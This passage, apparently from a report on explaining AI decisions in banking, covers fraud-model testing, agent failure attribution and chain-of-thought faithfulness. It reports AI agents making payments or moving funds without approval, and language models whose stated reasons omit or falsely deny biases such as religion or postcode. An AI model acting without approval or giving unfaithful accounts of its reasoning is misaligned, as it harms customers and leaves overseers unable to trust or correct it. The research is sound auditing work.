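Professionals may follow faulty advice from an AI even when an explanation exposes the fault. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, had 1,411 banking and recruitment professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. Some had advice from an AI that graded men above women and Germans above Italians. Its explanation, based on LIME, showed these grades, and the researchers warned participants that relying on it could lead them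 to discriminate. Participants followed this AI's advice as readily as advice from an AI that left out sex and nationality. Those without AI tended to favour women, while those with the discriminatory AI tended to favour men. All the advice came with an explanation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the explanation's effect, but it shows that disclosing a discriminatory criterion did not stop people from following it.

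Explanations have helped in other fields. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, gave experts heatmaps showing which parts of an image had influenced an AI. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was a fifth of that with unexplained AI. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), guidance on which features to look at raised accuracy on cybersecurity alerts from 65.4% to 86.5% and cut the time per alert from 187 to 142 seconds. However, the reported statistics imply that the *ContextBuddy* study had only about 13 participants, and the gain in accuracy disappeared when they could switch between the selected features and the full set.

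A likely reason for the difference is that an inspector can look at the highlighted part of an image and see whether there is a defect, while a fraud reviewer who reads "no payment history" has to open other records to check it. If so, a link to the customer's account would help the reviewer more than a more precise attribution.

Results from systems in use are harder to interpret. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on a system for finding money mules, people who move criminal money through their own accounts. In its first month with three analysts, the share of alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61% to over 89%. But the system also changed how suspicious accounts were detected, and that change may have caused all of the improvement. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering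 professionals gave higher ratings to explanations that traced the path of the money than to lists of features. The study measured opinions, though, and the fraud analysts' confidence in explanations was not accompanied by better decisions.

### Testing how the system behaves

A bank can also look for faults by changing inputs and observing what the system does. Cickovic and Serafino recommend examining how outputs change under structured "what if" variations, but leave the details open. For replaced cards, a validator could proceed as follows:

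1. She takes 300 recent payments that the system approved and that turned out to be honest.
2. She makes a copy of each in which the customer replaced her card the day before and everything else is the same.
3. She runs the copies through the whole system, including the software that looks up payment histories.
4. She counts how many copies the system holds.

The number of wrongly held copies should be close to zero, but with the fault it will be about six. The test has a 99.8% chance of producing at least one wrongly held copy, whereas explaining 300 random payments had a 3% chance of including an affected case. The test is much more likely to reveal the fault because every copy has the feature that triggers it.

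The third step matters because the model itself works properly. If the validator tested only the model, she would have to enter the payment history herself, and the model would score the correct history correctly. The fault is in the software that supplies the data, so only a test of the whole system can reveal it.

She also has to think of testing replaced cards, but she doesn't have to guess that they are the problem, because she can test many other changes too, such as a new address, a new phone or a first payment in a foreign currency. Testing 1,000 kinds of change on 300 payments takes 300,000 runs, less than 1% of what the system handles in a day.

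Comparing customer groups requires no extra runs because the bank already records its decisions. With the fault, the system holds about 2.1% of payments on recently replaced cards and 0.09% of other payments. Banks can use the same comparison to look for discrimination if they have data on the relevant characteristic. A difference between groups doesn't by itself prove a fault, since some groups may carry more risk. But Gaudeul and colleagues favour this kind of outcome monitoring because individual reviewers could not be relied on to prevent discrimination.

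A bank can also run a simpler model alongside the main one and study the payments on which they disagree. A short scorecard that used the customer's account history instead of her card history would approve most of the 5,000 payments, and the validator would soon notice that they were all on replaced cards. The simpler model should use different data where possible, because two models using the same faulty data might well agree. Disagreements can also help the bank decide which cases need human review. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) includes a rule for sending some cases to human reviewers and resolving the rest automatically.

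Outcomes analysis would expose the fault within a day or two, once customers had confirmed their payments. If one in five held payments is normally fraudulent, the fault would reduce that share to less than one in 100 for recently replaced cards.

Monitoring for drift, meaning gradual or sudden changes in the data, is less reliable than it sounds. The Federal Reserve's guidance asks banks to monitor models in light of changes in products, clients, data and markets. Many banks use the population stability index, which compares how inputs or scores are spread across ranges in two periods:

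$$\text{PSI} = \sum_k (a_k - e_k)\,\ln\frac{a_k}{e_k}$$

Here $a_k$ is the current share of payments in range *k*, and $e_k$ is the share in an earlier period. Suppose 0.5% of payments had no history before the update, mostly because the customers were new, and 1% have none afterwards. The index is about 0.0035, far below the 0.1 that analysts commonly treat as the first sign of a problem. But with 50 million payments a day, chance would normally move the share by only about 0.001 percentage points, so it does not explain a rise of 0.5 percentage points. The usual threshold works for detecting shifts in the whole customer base but misses faults that affect small groups. A bank with this much data should also track small groups separately and compare their shares before and after every software update.

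### What testing misses

A test finds only the faults that it triggers. Testing 1,000 changes one at a time takes little computing, but some faults appear only when changes are combined, such as when a customer has replaced her card and is also abroad. There are almost 500,000 pairs of changes, and testing each on 300 payments would take 150 million runs, or three days' worth of payments. Testing every set of three would take nearly three years' worth. Validators therefore have to use their knowledge of the business to choose which combinations to test, and fraudsters look for the ones they left out. The bank depends on monitoring to catch faults in untested combinations, but monitoring works only after a fault has begun to affect customers.

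Outcomes analysis works for held payments, which customers can confirm, but in lending the bank never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of default for a group of applicants whose true risk is 8%, and the bank refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 10%. The bank refuses the whole group, so it never gets the repayment data that would reveal the error, even though its figures for accepted borrowers may look excellent.

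The bank could find the error by lending to a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse. If it made 200 such loans to this group, the model would predict 40 defaults, give or take about 11, but only about 16 would occur. If the model is right, however, 40 defaults at £5,000 a loan could lose the bank up to £200,000. The bank could instead check credit bureau records to see how refused applicants fared with other lenders. This costs less but leaves out everyone whom other lenders also refused. Those who did get a loan may have had a different interest rate or a smaller amount to repay, which affects whether they default.

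Even thorough testing does not explain why a bank refused a particular customer. A bank that showed its model was right about 99.99% of applicants would still have a legal duty to explain each refusal. The customer also has a practical interest in the reason, because she may be among the 0.01% the model got wrong.

Individual complaints can also reveal what to test. The customer at the hotel reception desk knows that he replaced his card last week, but the call-centre employee may not. If the employee tells him that the system held his payment because he had no payment history, he can reply that he has banked there for 20 years. If only 2% of the 5,000 affected customers complained, the bank would still receive about 100 such complaints a day. Someone has to record the complaints with the explanations given and look for what they have in common. The validator could then test replaced cards,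 confirm the fault and identify every payment it affected, including those of the 4,900 customers who never called.

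## How to explain a sequence of actions by an agent

A fraud model scores every payment on the same inputs, so a validator who suspects it scores payments from replaced cards incorrectly can change one input and see how the score changes. An agent chooses what to look up as it goes, so its investigations of two similar fraud alerts can differ from the second step on.

### From one output to a trajectory

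A scoring model is a fixed function, $y = f(x)$, where *x* is the list of inputs, *f* the model and *y* the score. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, contrast this with an agent's trajectory:

$$\tau = \bigl((s_t, a_t, o_t)_{t=0}^{T-1},\; s_T\bigr)$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's state at step *t*, $a_t$ is the action it takes in that state, $o_t$ is the observation that comes back, and *T* marks the end of the task. The formula lists these three for each step in order and finishes with the final state, $s_T$. For an agent built on a language model, Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, takes the state to be everything the model receives before it decides: its instructions, the descriptions of its tools, and all earlier messages and results. The same state can lead to different actions, because the model picks its words partly at random:

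$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

The function π gives the probability of each possible action in state $s_t$. Each action and observation then becomes part of the next state, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

### A wrongly frozen account

Suppose a customer normally transfers about £1,500 a month. In three days she sends £24,000 to a builder she has paid twice before, and monitoring software raises an alert. The bank's 2023 policy required investigators to freeze any account with such a jump in transfers. The current policy requires a freeze only if the recipient is new, and otherwise requires investigators to ring the customer. The bank still has both versions in its document collection, and the agent finds the old one.

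| Step | What the state adds | Action | Observation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The alert and the bank's instructions | Request the account history | £24,000 in three days, to a known recipient |
| 1 | The account history | Search for the policy on large transfers | The 2023 policy |
| 2 | The 2023 policy | Classify the account as suspicious | The case system records the classification |
| 3 | The classification | Place a hold on the account | The hold takes effect |
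| 4 | The hold | Write to the customer | The letter goes out |

The customer complains, and an employee applies SHAP to the classification, using the facts in the account history as inputs. Suppose that, with the 2023 policy in its context, a language model classifies an account like hers as suspicious 95% of the time and an account with ordinary transfers 5% of the time. SHAP attributes nearly all of the 90-point difference to the spike in transfers. This explanation is faithful to the classification step, because the spike did produce the classification given that policy. It also sounds like a good reason for a hold, but it leaves out the policy, which was the source of the error.

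The employee could add the policy as an input, with the current version as the alternative. The model then outputs "suspicious" 95% of the time if the spike and the old policy are both present, and 5% of the time otherwise, so SHAP attributes 45 percentage points to each. The policy now appears in the explanation, but only because the employee already suspected it and had the right version to replace it with.

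### Why attribution does not carry over

The general argument runs as follows:

1. An attribution method divides one output among a fixed set of inputs.
2. An agent selects its own inputs as it goes.
3. What needs explaining may be an action in the middle of the trajectory and not the final output.
4. An attribution for one output therefore does not explain the trajectory.

The Shapley formula requires a fixed set of inputs because the analyst has to rerun the model with some inputs replaced and the rest unchanged. If she removes the account history from an agent's state, the agent may request it again or look somewhere else, so she would be comparing two different investigations.

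The Shapley formula can also divide credit among things other than inputs. *AgentSHAP* (2025) applies it to an agent's tools. In the fraud alert, this would show that the policy search mattered, but not that it had returned an outdated document.

Agents select their own inputs. *AMLBench* (2026), a test based on real money-laundering incidents, includes an agent that traces stolen funds, choosing each query after reading the results of earlier ones. The inputs can also vary with the model. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) simulated customer support at a financial firm with 698 policy and product documents. On the same tasks, Claude-4.5-Opus ran 8.7 searches on average and GPT-5.2 ran 18.5. With the same search tool, Claude-4.5-Opus found 57% of the documents a task required, while GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off found 28%.

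A document the agent never found cannot receive a score, even if its absence caused the failure. Agents also fail when they have the documents they need. The best agent completed 25.5% of the tasks, and even with every necessary document supplied, the best result was 39.7%. These models are several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The distinction between failing to find a document and failing to apply it still matters, because a bank would fix the first in its search system and the second in the agent.

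The best evidence that intermediate actions matter in banking comes from *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), which gave four current models 50 tasks at two simulated banks and ran each task eight times per model. In one task, the agent had to settle the sale of a truck and divide the remaining $10,105.91 between the customer's operating account and his credit line. The customer wanted to keep some of it for payroll but had not said how much. In one attempt, the agent noted that nobody had given an amount, moved everything into the operating account anyway, and offered to change it later. The simulated bank employee told it to leave things as they were.

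The agent's error was moving the money before asking, which the final balances do not show. Even an agent that guessed the right payroll figure, $6,000, would fail this task. On nine tasks that Rupawalla checked for approvals, agents made payments in 255 attempts. In 31 of these they had no approval, and in another 10 they paid a different amount from the approved one. Rupawalla's firm keeps the tasks private, so outsiders cannot check the results, and language models did part of the grading. But whatever the exact rates, a payment can produce the correct balance without being permitted.

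Attribution can still describe a single step accurately, as it did for the classification of the builder's customer. But it is hard to know which step to examine and what to count as its inputs.

### Treating the whole agent as one function

A defender of attribution could reply that an agent, together with its tools and documents, is still a function that takes an alert and returns a hold or a clearance. The bank can therefore vary the details of the alert and see how the outcome changes, without examining the steps in between.

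Randomness makes this harder but still possible. In Rupawalla's tests, 126 of the 200 combinations of model and task had both passes and failures among eight attempts from the same starting point, so one run with an altered alert shows very little. The analyst has to treat the probability of a hold as the output, as Shah does, and estimate it from repeated runs. She needs about 400 runs of each version to detect a change from 50% to 60% with reasonable confidence.

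An alert with ten details to vary has 1,024 combinations, so running each one 100 times takes 102,400 runs. Chaduvula and colleagues paid $11.36 for 50 runs on airline tasks, or about 23 cents each. At that price, an exact SHAP explanation of one alert would cost about $23,000. Sampling ten random orders of the details would reduce this to about 9,200 runs and $2,100, but would introduce some error. A bank might spend that much to explain a serious incident, but not to explain every frozen account.

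More fundamentally, the 2023 policy is not one of the alert's details, so varying them would not expose it. Doing so would show that the size of the transfers mattered, which the bank already knew. To find the fault, the analyst would have to treat the document collection as an input too, remove the old policy and rerun the case. The holds would largely disappear, so the defender is right that varying the starting conditions can expose the fault. But removing each of the 698 documents in turn, with ten runs per removal, would take almost 7,000 runs and still miss a fault that appears only when two documents are both present.

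A method that looks only at alerts and outcomes cannot reveal errors that leave the outcome unchanged, however many times the bank runs the agent. Suppose a fraudster had tricked the customer into paying the "builder" and freezing the account was correct. The agent would have reached the right result by applying a policy no longer in force, and the method would count the case as a success. A validator needs to know about the error because it could lead the agent to freeze another customer's account over a legitimate payment.

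### What traces revealed about failed runs

If attribution for single outputs is unsuitable, the obvious alternative is to examine the decision trace, the stored record of the agent's steps. Chaduvula and colleagues compared the two approaches in separate experiments.

The attribution experiment used two models trained to sort online job advertisements into IT and non-IT jobs. The models' predictions were explained with SHAP and LIME, then the inputs were changed slightly to test how well the rankings of words held up. The average rank correlation was 0.86 for a logistic regression and 0.61 for a small neural network. These correlations measure the stability of the explanations and do not show that they were faithful.

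For agents, they used 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight, and 33 research tasks on the web. An agent built on o4-mini did the airline tasks and one built on GPT-4.1 did the others. Another language model, GPT-5, then read each trace without being told whether the agent had succeeded. It marked whether the agent had violated any of six requirements:

- acting in line with the user's goal
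- keeping to a coherent plan
- choosing suitable tools
- calling the tools correctly
- keeping consistent track of the state of the task
- noticing errors and recovering from them

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 found inconsistent tracking of state in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. An agent with this fault might keep using a booking detail that has since changed. Runs with the fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it.

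The evidence is weaker than the ratio suggests. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. If the fault were really equally common in both groups, a gap this large would appear in about 3% of such experiments. But the researchers examined six requirements, so the chance of at least one such gap is closer to 15%. The result also did not appear on the web tasks, where GPT-5 found inconsistent tracking in 45% of the failures and in one of the two successes.

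*From Features to Actions* describes poor tool choice as the decisive fault on the web tasks, because it appeared in 48% of failed runs and in neither of the two successful ones. But even if successful runs had this fault just as often, there would be about a one in four chance that neither of the two had it.

The experiments also did not show attribution failing on an agent. The only attribution method the researchers tried on the agent data was SHAP, which they applied to a small logistic regression that predicted success from GPT-5's six labels. It ranked alignment with the goal, state tracking and correct tool calls as most important overall but, as they say, could not show what went wrong in a particular run. They never applied SHAP or LIME to an agent's own decisions. They also tested the two approaches on different tasks, none of them in banking, so the comparison cannot separate the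 effect of the method from the effect of the task. The case against attribution for agents therefore rests mainly on the argument above. A fairer experiment would plant a known error in one set of runs and test whether each method finds it.

Chaduvula and colleagues also propose that an explanation of a run should combine a description of the steps, the evidence behind them, such as tool results and retrieved documents, and checks on whether the description is reliable. In the case of the frozen account, this would at least show the 2023 policy to the employee who handles the complaint.

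### The limits of reading a trace

The employee might still not notice anything wrong. The agent kept to a sensible plan, called its tools correctly and complied with the policy it had read. GPT-5 could well have marked all six requirements as met, because only the policy's date reveals the error, and only to a reader who knows that a newer version exists.

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic way to read a trace. Their software splits the task into separate requirements. At each step, it records whether the agent acts as if a requirement is settled and whether anything in the trace supports that. It then writes a plain-language description of the run. If the agent had frozen the account without looking up any policy, the software should report an action without support. In the actual case, it would count the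 2023 policy as support. It would detect the error only if someone had listed "the policy is still in force" as a requirement. Vineis and colleagues state that they do not try to judge whether the agent's answer is correct.

Citations have the same weakness. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system for money-laundering alerts that must cite evidence for its recommendation and list contradicting or missing evidence separately. It scored 0.98 out of 1 for the validity of its citations. A citation of the 2023 policy would also count as valid, since the document exists and does tell investigators to freeze the account. The system also changes small details of a case and checks whether the recommendation and its stated reasons change coherently. It scored only 0.76 on that test.

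Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They argue that someone who reads a finished trace cannot tell what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. In their example, a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks had reached the agent through the response of an online service, but 84.6% of all the test cases were built that way. The first figure therefore mostly reflects how the collection was designed and does not show that such responses are especially dangerous.

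A bank could easily make the same mistake. If 80% of its wrongly frozen accounts involve a policy search, the bank can't tell whether searches are linked to the errors until it knows how many correctly handled accounts also involve one. Chaduvula and colleagues compared failed with successful runs, which avoids this mistake. But inconsistent state tracking could still accompany failure without causing it, for example if both are more common on long and difficult tasks.

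### Changing one step and running the rest again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want causal claims to rest on experiments. The bank would return the agent to an earlier state, change only the suspected cause, and let the agent continue. For the frozen account, an employee could replace the 2023 policy with the current one just after the search. If nearly all of ten runs with the old policy end in a hold and nearly all of ten with the current policy end in a phone call, she has good evidence that the policy caused the hold. At 23 cents a run, this costs less than $5. It is far cheaper than SHAP for the whole agent because it tests only one suspicion and large effects can be detected in few runs.

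She does not need to suspect the policy beforehand. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document at a time from a search's results and replays the run from that step, leaving everything earlier unchanged. If the policy search returned ten documents, replaying the run ten times for each deletion would take 100 runs and cost about $23. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several corrected versions of each step and tests whether any of them changes the outcome. This helps when nobody knows what the right action was, though it can miss a cause if the model does not propose the right correction.

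Because agents are random, a rerun can end differently even if the change had no effect. *ReplayRCA* (2026) corrects for this with a placebo, which restores the agent's original action at the same step and lets the agent continue afresh. Suppose the customer avoids a hold in 95 of 100 runs with a corrected search, but also in 30 of 100 placebo runs with the original search. The correction then accounts for 65 percentage points.

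Shah tests steps without supplying any correction. The agent simply decides again at a given step and continues from there. Suppose that the search returns the old policy 40% of the time, depending on how the agent words its query, and that the agent freezes the account whenever it reads that policy. The results would be:

| Agent decides again from | Runs that end in a hold |
| --- | --- |
| The request for the account history | 40% |
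| The policy search | 40% |
| The classification | 100% |
| The hold | 100% |

There was nothing wrong with the request for the account history, but it seems to matter as much as the policy search because an agent restarted from the request also has to repeat the search. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a fresh decision still changes the outcome, which here is the policy search. The step that carries out a harmful action is often not the one that determined it, and an employee who blamed the hold itself would be picking a step two steps too late.

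If the search returned the old policy however the agent worded its query, having the agent decide again at any step would not change the outcome, and the method would find no responsible decision. This would suggest that the fault lay in the bank's document collection rather than in the agent's choices, which the bank could confirm by swapping the policies as before.

These methods are still at an early stage. Shah validated the software only on small artificial cases with known answers, and the software does not cover tools with real side effects. A bank could not use it on live accounts, where each rerun might freeze an account or send another letter. The bank would need a simulated copy of its systems and a decision trace complete enough to restore the agent's state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had language models classify 41 papers on agents' failures, and found that at most three had restored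 an intermediate state and let the same agent continue from there.

### Failures among several agents

A bank may divide an investigation among several agents, so that one gathers the account history, another finds the policy, a third decides and a fourth writes to the customer. After a wrongful hold, the bank will want to know which of them to repair. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a definition that many later papers use. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the trajectory ends in failure and 0 if it ends in success, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the trajectory that results from correcting the action of agent *i* at step *t*. The error is decisive if

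$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If there are several decisive errors, they attribute the failure to the earliest. In the frozen account example, that is the retrieval of the 2023 policy. The error people notice may come much later and from another agent, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead looks for the earliest step after which failure is inevitable. By this definition the failure step is the hold, because until then the deciding agent could still have checked the date on the policy. The previous definition identifies the agent that introduced the error, while this one identifies the last agent that could have stopped it. A bank has reason to care about both, since it can remove the old policy and also require a date check before any hold. But two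 reports on the same incident could correctly name different agents, so each should state the definition it uses.

Finding the decisive error is hard even for people. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents, and three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours labelling them. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and had to discuss some cases before they agreed.

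The researchers then asked language models to find the errors by reading the logs. GPT-4o was best at identifying the agent that made the error when shown the whole log, and best at identifying the step where it occurred when shown one step at a time.

| | Best method | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct agent | 53.5% | 20.6% |
| Correct step | 14.2% | 11.6% |

The guessing rates are averages over the same two groups of systems, one generated by an algorithm and one built by hand. Compared with guessing, GPT-4o was somewhat useful for finding the agent and hardly useful for finding the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier partly because an agent may act many times in one log, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. Accuracy on steps fell to almost zero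 in the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

The 14.2% is better read as a historical figure, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are much more capable, though it is unclear how much better they are at this task. The figure is still cited as the state of the art, including by Shah in 2026. A newer data set, Who&When Pro, would suit a fresh test. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, its makers inserted one error into each of 12,326 runs, so they know where each error is without relying on experts.

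The weak methods of 2025 were often wrong about single cases, but each method's results could still be useful when added up over many cases. Across all the logs from the hand-built system, every method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A bank could use such a count to decide which agent to improve first, but not to answer the customer with the frozen account, who is asking about one case.

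If an explanation only has to say what would have prevented an outcome, a failure can be explained even when no single agent caused it. By that standard, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey, goes too far in suggesting that when several learning agents interact, it may be impossible in principle to explain an outcome because no agent "decided" it. Suppose the bank freezes an account only if one agent retrieves the old policy and another overlooks that the recipient is known. Correcting either error prevents the freeze, so testing them separately makes each look fully responsible.

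Shah handles such cases by applying the Shapley formula to steps instead of inputs. In an artificial case where failure required two errors, the method gave the errors shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and gave an irrelevant third step a share of about zero. The method can therefore divide responsibility between steps, though the number of runs it needs grows quickly with the number of steps. The bank also can't determine from the shares alone which error to correct. If removing the old policy takes five minutes and retraining the other agent takes a month, the bank should start with the policy, even though both errors have about the same share.

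## Explanations written by language models

Asking an agent's language model for its reasons takes one more line in the prompt, whereas rerunning the agent from an earlier step takes a copy of the bank's systems and many runs. The answer also comes in plain English. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, notes that loan officers and applicants can follow a paragraph about income and debts but don't read the list of signed numbers that SHAP produces. But a language model writes fluently whether or not its text has any basis in the data, and the paper warns that an unfounded reason can be more persuasive than the correct one.

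### Reasons before and after the answer

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, so these steps can affect the answer. But they don't necessarily determine it, because any detail of the application in the prompt can influence the answer without appearing in the steps.

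If a bank asks a language model for its reasons after the model has answered, the explanation cannot have affected the answer. The model generates the explanation from the application, the answer and the request for reasons. The explanation may be correct, but an outsider who read the same file might also guess the reasons correctly.

Suppose a bank has a language model read loan applications and write a memo with a recommendation. An applicant earns £31,000, and the memo recommends refusal because her income is too low for the repayments. A validator runs the application 100 times as submitted, then 100 times with each of three changes:

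| Version of the application | Memos recommending refusal |
| --- | --- |
| As submitted | 84 |
| Income raised to £45,000 | 83 |
| Income raised to £60,000 | 81 |
| Original income, postcode in a richer area | 20 |

Although the postcode affected the decisions and income made almost no difference, nearly all the refusal memos cite income and only two mention the postcode. A loan officer would see nothing odd in these memos. If the bank copied the stated reason into its refusal letter, an applicant might get a better-paid job, reapply and be refused again.

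### Testing with altered cues

The validator's experiment is a version of the usual test of whether stated reasoning is faithful:

1. Choose a cue, meaning a detail that might influence the answer.
2. Make two versions of each case that differ only in the cue.
3. Run both versions and check whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain.
4. Where the answers differ, check whether the stated reasoning gives the cue as a reason.

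*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, is a well-known early measurement of how often models disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer, or an answer placed in the question's metadata. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful explanations without planting hints. One sign is a model answering yes to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

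Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, applied the test to lending. They gave seven models up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications and had another language model propose cues and write the paired versions. They reported a cue if it shifted approvals significantly and the models cited it in their reasoning for no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

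| Change to the application | Models that shifted without citing it | Rise in approvals, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A woman instead of a man | Five of the seven | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Better English | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| More formal tone | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| An ethnic or racial minority instead of the majority | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B | 2.0 to 6.0 |
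| A minority religion instead of the majority one | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |

One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, and the stated reason was that the debt-to-income ratio was too high. It approved the other, which had the same ratio, and the stated reason was that good creditworthiness outweighed the ratio. Neither answer gave religion as a reason.

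The model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped in the religion test. That figure probably overstates how much the model left out. The reported p-value implies that about 350 decisions flipped, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Because a model's answers can vary from run to run, the 130 flips against and an equal number in favour probably have little to do with religion, and the reasoning was not wrong to omit it there. Religion probably did change the remaining 90 or so decisions. The reasoning cited religion in about 43 flipped decisions (12.4% of 350), so even if all 43 were among those 90, it left religion out of more than half of them.

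The method works reasonably well on models with known biases. When Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain applicants secretly, their software caught 85% of the secret biases and never wrongly reported one that the model had disclosed. However, the test counts a cue as mentioned even if the model dismisses it, so it can't catch a false denial. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, often noted an applicant's background and called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The test also misses any cue that nobody proposes. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. Training a model to reason did not seem to help, since QwQ-32B and a related model without that training mentioned cues at almost identical rates.

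*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* and *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* use financial records to compare language models' stated reasons with SHAP values. A mismatch between the two is harder to interpret than a flipped decision, because SHAP values are ambiguous when inputs are correlated.

### What an omission proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. A short text can't report everything in a computation that involves billions of numbers. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that omitted a hint was rated faithful on other tests. When the researchers allowed more computation per question, the share of reasoning that mentioned the hint rose greatly, reaching up to 90% in some settings.

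They also found that an unmentioned hint can change the answer by influencing the written reasoning. In the loan memo, the postcode might lead the model to describe the applicant's income as "stretched", and that word might then lead to the refusal. The memo would then have contributed to the recommendation without showing the postcode's influence. The two descriptions of the same debt ratio in the religion example may have arisen this way. The difference between a false account and an incomplete one matters to a validator studying how the model works. It matters less to the applicant, because US law entitles her to the principal reasons, and a memo that leaves out the postcode omits one of them.

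A different test asks how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave five predictor models a case, the answer of the model under study, and a similar case that differed in at most two details. The predictors guessed the answer to the second case, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

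$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *A* is the predictors' accuracy. If they are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations provide 0.09/0.30, or 30%, of the possible gain. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. The 7,000 pairs of cases came from seven data sets, including one on personal income and one on the results of a bank's marketing campaign. Explanations from the model under study also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when those models were stronger, so they contained useful information that the other models did not provide.

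In the same experiment, all five predictors made wrong predictions after reading 5% to 15% of the explanations. Some of those predictions would probably have been wrong anyway. In the income data, these failures were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. These findings are compatible with the lending results, because Mayne and colleagues measured how informative explanations were overall, while Arcuschin and colleagues searched for details that the explanations left out. An explanation can be useful on average and still mislead readers about how an important change would affect the decision. For example, a reader of the loan memo would correctly expect most similar applicants to be refused, but would wrongly expect the same applicant to be refused in a richer area.

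### When the reasons help a reviewer

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that banks and other users should not rely on written reasoning alone to understand a model, but supports keeping it for communication and monitoring. This is sensible, because a reviewer can check a memo against the file without knowing whether it reflects how the model reached its recommendation. If the memo puts the applicant's income at £13,000 and her payslip shows £31,000, the loan officer has found an error worth correcting, even if the recommendation depended on the postcode.

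A memo without errors proves little, because the model can also write one for the opposite recommendation. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research that separates faithfulness from "monitorability" for a similar reason: reasoning can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors.

An explanation helps a reviewer more when she can check the reasons it gives. In the experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people could not verify a model's answers, and seeing its reasoning or an after-the-fact explanation made them accept more answers, right or wrong. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) cites earlier findings that explanations help only when people can verify the answer, and that people verify it only when this takes little effort. Long reasoning makes verification harder. Participants in *When the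 Chain Breaks* (2026) found it repetitive and badly organised, and relied instead on web searches and their own knowledge.

Quoted passages, like those suggested earlier for the facts in a scorecard, would help the loan officer find the misread payslip but not the postcode, which the memo doesn't mention. The altered-cue test is better for finding omissions. It covers the system as a whole, so validators can run it without slowing individual decisions.

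### Letters about decisions made by rules

A bank can avoid some of these problems by letting a readable model or a set of rules make the decision and using a language model only to write the letter explaining it. The letter can then be checked against the true reasons. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested 20 language models on writing such explanations, using rules for US public benefits and for access to computer systems. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and already owned a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualified it. Gemma 4 12B correctly wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit but left out the home. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, the agency would refuse it again because of the home.

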